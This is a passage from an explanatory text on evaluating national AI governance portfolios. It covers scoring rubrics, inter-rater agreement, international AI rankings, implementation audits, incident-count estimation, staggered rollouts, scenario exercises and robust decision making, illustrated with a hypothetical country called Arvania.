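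A row's urgency depends on more than its number of empty cells. The row for job losses has four, but job losses tend to develop over years, and the government can pay for retraining without any new AI rule. The row for fraud has three, but fraud is a crime whatever software the criminal uses, and the police already have the power and money to pursue it. Dangerous model capabilities are a bigger worry because the harm could be irreversible, the row contains nothing binding, and the team found no older law that covers the same risk.

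Within that row, Arvania's officials would get more from a binding duty to report incidents than from filling the empty cell for restrictions with a power to stop a dangerous model. Arvania has no frontier developer and little testing capacity, so they would have trouble knowing when to use that power. Its cyber agency already accepts voluntary reports, so parliament would only need to specify what firms must report, including near misses, and add a 72-hour deadline and a fine. The duty should cover developers that sell advanced models in Arvania and also the banks, power companies and cloud providers that use them there, because the government can reach local firms more easily. Reporting will not prevent the first incident, but it could give officials the evidence they need to prevent later ones and to write a sensible rule on stopping models.

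The government should also fund the authority that handles requests for human review. This requires no new law, so the money can go into the next budget without delaying the reporting bill. Together, the two changes would raise operative coverage from 12% to 20%, although the minister's figure would still be 56%.

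## How can a national portfolio be evaluated?

Funding Arvania's review authority would raise the operative coverage on its governance map, but the map wouldn't show whether anyone then received a fairer decision. Evaluators have to ask separately whether the portfolio is well designed, whether officials are carrying it out, whether it has changed what firms and agencies do, and whether it has reduced harm.

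A policy's sound design is weak evidence that it is being carried out, and carrying it out is weak evidence that it achieves its aim. New York City's hiring law looks sensible, but the city enforced it weakly and few employers posted an audit. Researchers have mostly counted audits and notices, so their work doesn't show whether fewer applicants suffered discrimination.

The evidence also gets harder to collect with each question. Anyone can read a law, but showing that it reduced harm requires estimating how much harm would have occurred without it.

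### Scoring the design

For the design question, Prabhakar and colleagues have written a rubric with five categories and 25 criteria.

| Category | Examples of what it covers | Criteria | Default weight of each criterion in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance and safety | Testing, human control, containment | 5 | 4% |
| Effectiveness and feasibility | Authority, staff, money, enforcement | 6 | 3.3% |
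| Comprehensiveness and scope | AI's whole lifecycle, range of risks | 5 | 4% |
| User rights, protection and agency | Fairness, explanation, privacy, accountability | 4 | 5% |
| Socioeconomic impact and innovation | Public benefit, growth, equity | 5 | 4% |

Each criterion contains several narrower sub-criteria, which evaluators score from 1 to 5. A 1 means a defined search found nothing. A 2 means the portfolio acknowledges the issue but makes no specific commitments. A 3 is for a concrete provision with important gaps, and a 4 is for clear provisions that cover most of the issue. A 5 also requires the portfolio to set out in detail who acts, how, and within what scope. Evaluators give the highest score whose whole description fits the evidence, so a single excellent clause isn't enough for a 5.

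One sub-criterion is whether the policy requires independent audits. A national version of New York's hiring law would probably score a 3, because it would require audits for some high-risk uses. The score would be the same whether or not the audits caught discrimination.

The total is a set of averages inside averages. Sub-criteria average into criteria, criteria into categories, and categories into one number:

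Total = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₃C₃ + w₄C₄ + w₅C₅

Here C is a category's score and w is its weight, which is 20% by default. Because the categories contain different numbers of criteria, a criterion about rights counts one and a half times as much as one about institutions, which matters when comparing close totals.

The total can also hide large differences. Countries A and B both score 15 in total, but A scores 4, 2, 3, 2 and 4 in the five categories, and B scores 3 in each.

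| Weighting | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Safety 40%, others 15% each | 3.25 | 3.0 |
| Rights 40%, others 15% each | 2.75 | 3.0 |

For country A, the second row is 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × (2 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 3.25. Either country can score higher, depending on the weights the evaluator chooses. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore require evaluators to declare and justify special weights before scoring, and to also publish the result under equal weights. They advise readers to start with the category scores, which would show that country A has strong safety provisions and weak rights.

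If the search can't settle whether a provision exists, perhaps because nobody on the team reads the language well enough, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. A country with sub-scores of 4 and 2 and one item not scorable then averages 3. Scoring the missing item as absent, with a 1, would lower the average to 2.33 and penalise the country for publishing badly. But leaving the item out amounts to assuming that it would score the average of the other two. The true average could be anywhere from 2.33 to 3.67, and reporting that range would be more honest.

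#### Do evaluators agree?

Two evaluators should score the portfolio separately and measure their agreement before they discuss it. The simple percentage of matching scores can mislead because some matches happen by luck. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one:

Kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed ÷ average disagreement expected by chance)

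Suppose two evaluators score ten sub-criteria, match on eight and differ by two points on the other two. Kappa is 0.6, which is moderately good, if each gave five 2s and five 4s, but about −0.1 if each gave nine 4s and one 2. In the second case, they would match about that often by chance because almost all their scores are 4s. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also corrects for chance agreement and works for three or more evaluators.

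Prabhakar and colleagues have not applied this rubric to a complete portfolio, so nobody knows yet how well evaluators using it would agree. They give only a few illustrations. On legal force, the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get a 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework a 2. Those scores are fair as a comparison of legal force alone. But Japan's procurement guidance would also score low, even though Japanese companies reportedly treat such guidance as an order. Prabhakar and colleagues accept that their method favours what governments write down. It can underrate soft law that works and overrate a well-drafted statute that nobody enforces.

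Averages are also imprecise because they treat the steps between the five ordered scores as equal. In practice, the step from "absent" to "vague" may be much smaller than the step from "partial" to "clear".

Scoring a whole portfolio takes a lot of work, so some researchers score single documents instead. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a tool that rates an AI policy text, usually an American one, on its relevance to five areas: competition, safety and security, national security, industrial policy, and civil and human rights. The tool could help a legislator sort through hundreds of bills, but it can't show whether an older law already does what a bill proposes.

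### What country rankings measure

Ministers are more likely to hear about their country's place in an international ranking than about a rubric. Two of the broadest rankings measure different things.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on whether they have set up AI governance that respects human rights. Government policy makes up 60% of a country's score, general conditions such as the rule of law and cybersecurity 30%, and civil-society activity 10%. Countries lose between 4% and 10% of their score if researchers find documented cases of government misuse, such as social scoring. The researchers found such cases in 35 countries. Secretive governments have an advantage because the penalty depends on public evidence.

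The policy score depends heavily on the type of document a government has adopted. A country can earn up to 22 points on each of 17 topics. Up to 12 depend on the document type, with 7 for a guideline and 1 for a draft. Government programmes can add 6. A responsible body, an implementation plan, a budget and a monitoring arrangement together share a single point, and the researchers don't record plans or budgets for laws. An unfunded statute can therefore receive the same document score as a well-funded one.

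The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) of the firm Oxford Insights, assesses how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. It covers 195 governments and uses 69 indicators. Many of these measure computing infrastructure, skills and the strength of the AI industry, so a country can rise in the ranking by building data centres.

| Country | Responsible AI rank, with range under other assumptions | Readiness rank |
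|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 (1–1) | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 7 (6–11) | 3 |
| United States | 27 (21–33) | 1 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 31 (28–37) | 119 |
| South Korea | 37 (37–44) | 5 |
| China | 42 (40–72) | 8 |
| South Africa | 77 (48–79) | 65 |

Kyrgyzstan is the clearest example of why neither ranking should be treated as a general grade. It ranks just behind the United States on responsible AI but more than a hundred places behind it on readiness. Both results could be right, since a country can adopt policies on paper without having much of an AI industry.

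Recalculating the responsible AI ranking with different but reasonable methods gives a range of possible positions for each country. Norway comes first every time, but China could fall 30 places and South Africa could rise 29. A five-place rise by a country in the middle of the table is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

Changes over time are harder still to interpret. Adeleke and colleagues say that overall scores from their 2024 and 2026 editions are not comparable, because they changed the method. Oxford Insights also changed its central question in 2025, and the new method may account for some of China's rise from 23rd to 8th that year. The firm replaced its December 2025 rankings in January 2026 because they contained errors, so anyone citing them should check the version.

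Both rankings are also out of date. The responsible AI index uses policy evidence only up to 30 September 2025, ten months before the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Researchers could count the Act as a national framework for EU members, and eight of the top ten countries are EU members. Some of those eight may have received credit for duties that won't begin until December 2027.

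Adeleke and colleagues state that their index does not measure whether policies achieve their aims or how AI systems affect people. Readers cannot use either ranking to answer the questions about conduct and harm.

### Checking that officials carry it out

The responsible AI index contains some evidence on implementation. Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports signs of implementation in only 55% of cases in which a country had an active framework on a topic. In Africa, the figure was about 66% for frameworks on labour and skills and 20% for those on ethics and sustainability. One plausible reason is that a training course is easier to start than an oversight body and meets less opposition.

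A "sign of implementation" can be as little as one government programme, so a national evaluator should also check records of money spent against money promised, posts filled, complaints closed and inspections carried out. If Arvania's authority has funds for 20 staff but employs nine, and has closed 40 of 300 complaints, its problem is probably recruitment, which rewording a right would not fix.

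The number of fines is a poor measure by itself. A year without fines could mean that firms obeyed the law or that nobody checked. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to inspect some firms at random.

### Measuring conduct and harm

A government should decide what would count as success before it looks at any results, or it will be tempted to choose whichever figures improved. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents on AI from bodies such as the EU, the UN and the OECD, and identified 157 concepts related to successful AI. Eight of the 13 documents came from EU bodies, so another region might produce a different list. A government could reasonably choose five outcomes to track, since tracking 157 would be impractical.

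#### Staggered introduction

A government can estimate a rule's effect by introducing it in some places before others. Suppose Arvania requires welfare offices in half its regions to tell people when software scored their application, and extends the duty to the rest a year later. In the first group, the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 12% to 8%. In the regions still waiting, it falls from 11% to 10%. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a reduction of three percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give four.

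This comparison works only if the regions that adopt the rule first and those that wait would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the best-run regions volunteered to go first, they might have improved anyway, so Arvania should choose the order by lottery. The estimate of the rule's effect will also be too low if the waiting regions benefit from it, as they would if one company supplied software to every region and fixed it because of the new rule.

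An evaluator also needs figures from before a rule takes effect. The EU's postponement gives national authorities until December 2027 to record how often people currently receive notice, explanations and corrections. Without these records, they will have no reliable baseline for judging the duties later.

#### Near-miss sandbox applicants

Regulators pick promising firms for their sandboxes, so a fair comparison of admitted and rejected applicants includes only firms that scored just above or below the admission cutoff. If a sandbox admits every firm that scores at least 70 out of 100, firms that scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar apart from admission. The regulator can then follow both groups for two years and compare, for example, the number of serious faults in their products.

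The British fintech study used staggered entry to measure fundraising and survival. Applying either design to product safety would fill a larger gap in the evidence, but most AI sandboxes are too small to support such a study alone. The AI Airlock, for example, admitted seven of 51 applicants to its second phase. If five of those seven later sold a product without a serious fault, compared with two of the seven best rejected firms, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

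EU countries could overcome this by scoring applications in the same way and pooling their results. They would have to keep the scores and stay in touch with the firms they turned down, which busy authorities have little reason to do unless required to. If two firms are tied for the last available place, the regulator could also draw lots.

#### Compliance audits

To find out whether firms obey a rule, auditors should visit a random sample of all the firms it covers, including those that have never published anything. If 150 of 200 sampled firms comply, the true compliance rate is probably between 69% and 81%. Repeating the audit a year later would show whether conduct had changed.

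Listing the firms the rule covers is the hard part. When each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, as in New York, auditors have to ask a sample of all employers what software they use and decide for themselves whether the law covers it. The auditors should also be independent of the agency that enforces the law, which in New York missed most of the problems that state auditors found.

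#### Incident counts

The number of incident reports is easy to misread because it depends on both how many incidents occur and how willing people are to report them. A new reporting duty will probably raise the count even if AI is becoming safer.

Suppose Arvania received 40 reports of serious AI incidents in the year before a reporting duty began and 90 in the year after. Each year, researchers independently searched court records, hospital files and news stories and found 50 incidents. In the first year, ten of those 50 had also been reported to the government, which suggests a reporting rate of 20% and a true total of about 200. In the second year, 30 of the 50 had been reported, which suggests a rate of 60% and a total of about 150. The estimated number of incidents therefore fell by a quarter even though reports more than doubled.

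The correction assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. But the worst incidents tend to be on both, which makes the reporting rate look too high and the total too low. The researchers should therefore estimate serious and minor incidents separately. They should also divide by the amount of AI use, since 150 incidents would be a much better result if use had doubled.

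#### Scenario exercises

None of these designs works for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no cases to count, but a government can still rehearse its response. Organisers might give the safety institute a fictional test result on a Friday afternoon, showing that a model due for release on Monday can break into hospital networks. They then record where the message is delayed and how long it takes before someone with the legal power to act makes a decision.

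Evaluators could also send the government five fictional incident reports, each attributed to a different company but all with the same hidden cause. If nobody connects the reports, the government has found a gap in its portfolio without anyone getting hurt.

Such exercises test readiness, but officials who perform well in one may do worse in a real crisis, under pressure from a large developer's lawyers. Failures are more informative than successes because if no participant has the power to delay a release, the same will be true in an emergency.

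### An indicator for each instrument

A government that can't afford all these studies could start with one number for each type of instrument.

| Instrument | Indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Share of serious findings that led to a documented fix, or a published refusal, within 30 days | Staff may label fewer findings "serious" |
| Policy direction | Share of the bodies it addresses that changed a rule, contract or inspection within a year | Bodies may change their paperwork and nothing else |
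| Regulatory sandbox | Share of completed trials that led to new guidance, or a published decision to keep the old rule, within a year | The regulator may choose trials with easy lessons |
| Rights-based rule | Share of wrongly refused people, in a random sample of refusals, who got a correction within 90 days | Reviewers may disagree about which refusals were wrong |

The first three measure whether officials use what they learn, and only the last comes close to measuring harm. Judging an authority by the share of complaints it upholds is a common mistake, because most people with a good case may never have complained. The last measure samples refusals, so it includes those people too.

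Any of these figures will become less reliable if an agency's budget depends on it, so an outside auditor should check a few of the cases behind each one every year.

### When several instruments arrive together

If a government introduces an institute, a sandbox and a new right in the same year, and harm then falls, an evaluator cannot tell from national figures how much, if anything, each contributed. This is Tinbergen's problem in reverse, because there are three unknown effects and only one observed change from which to estimate them.

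Surveys of companies have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Sixty percent of businesses named the GDPR as an influence on their practices, 36% named the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and 33% named the US government's voluntary risk framework. These figures total 129%, so many businesses must have named more than one influence. The businesses may not know which mattered most, and a written policy is only a small step towards better conduct.

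Sometimes the credit can't be divided even in principle. Suppose Arvania randomly assigns its regions to four groups and counts wrongful refusals that remain uncorrected, per 1,000 wrongful refusals:

| What the region introduced | Uncorrected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 |
| Notice that software was involved | 880 |
| A right to human review | 850 |
| Both | 600 |

Notice alone corrects 20 cases and review alone corrects 50, but together they correct 300, because people have to know about the software before they think of asking for a review. An evaluator who tested only the notice would have recommended dropping it.

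Testing every combination of two instruments requires only four groups, but testing every combination of four would require 16, more than most countries can manage. A government should therefore test the pairs it most expects to interact and start other instruments at least a few months apart.

The effects of instruments aimed at frontier developers are harder to isolate, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If Britain's testing made a model safer, French users would benefit too, so comparing Britain with France wouldn't reveal the effect. The best available evidence is a detailed account of particular decisions. For example, to learn whether the UK institute's tests affected the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, an evaluator would need to know what safeguards OpenAI had planned before it saw the results.

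### Testing a portfolio across many futures

All these methods evaluate past performance, and a portfolio that worked in 2026 may fail when AI has changed. Robust decision making, a method developed largely by researchers at RAND, is meant for choices where people can't agree on what is likely. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, rather than looking for the best plan for the most probable one. They identify the conditions under which the plan fails, change it to deal with them, and test it again.

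A small invented example shows the steps. The numbers are total costs, including harm to the public and the expense of compliance, so lower is better.

| Future | Voluntary measures | Single statute | Mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, cooperative developers | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Fast progress, cooperative developers | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Fast progress, developers refuse access | 90 | 50 | 45 |
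| Widespread unfair decisions | 60 | 25 | 30 |
| Fast progress, government can't hire specialists | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Largest regret | 45 | 25 | 30 |

A plan's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. If developers refuse access, voluntary measures cost 90 and the best plan, the mixed portfolio, costs 45, so the regret of voluntary measures is 45. A cautious government might choose the plan whose largest regret across all futures is smallest, which here is the single statute.

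The mixed portfolio does well unless the government can't hire staff for the several specialist bodies it depends on. The government could reduce this weakness by merging two of those bodies and relying on a foreign institute for routine tests. The portfolio would then do slightly worse in most futures, with costs of 22, 33, 48, 30 and 50, but its largest regret would fall from 30 to 12, which is enough to beat the statute.

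A real analysis would use a computer model and far more futures. Six uncertain factors with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations. The analyst then searches the results for what the failures have in common, which might be a staff vacancy rate above 40%. The government can use that figure as a signpost in an adaptive plan and act before vacancies reach it.

The method has serious limits for AI. Someone has to put a number on harms as different as an unfair refusal and a pandemic, and a small change in those numbers can change which portfolio ranks first. The model also can't include a future that nobody thought of. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress badly, so analysts should include some futures in which AI advances faster than seems credible. They should also publish the model, so that people who disagree with its numbers can put in their own and see whether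 the same portfolio still ranks first.
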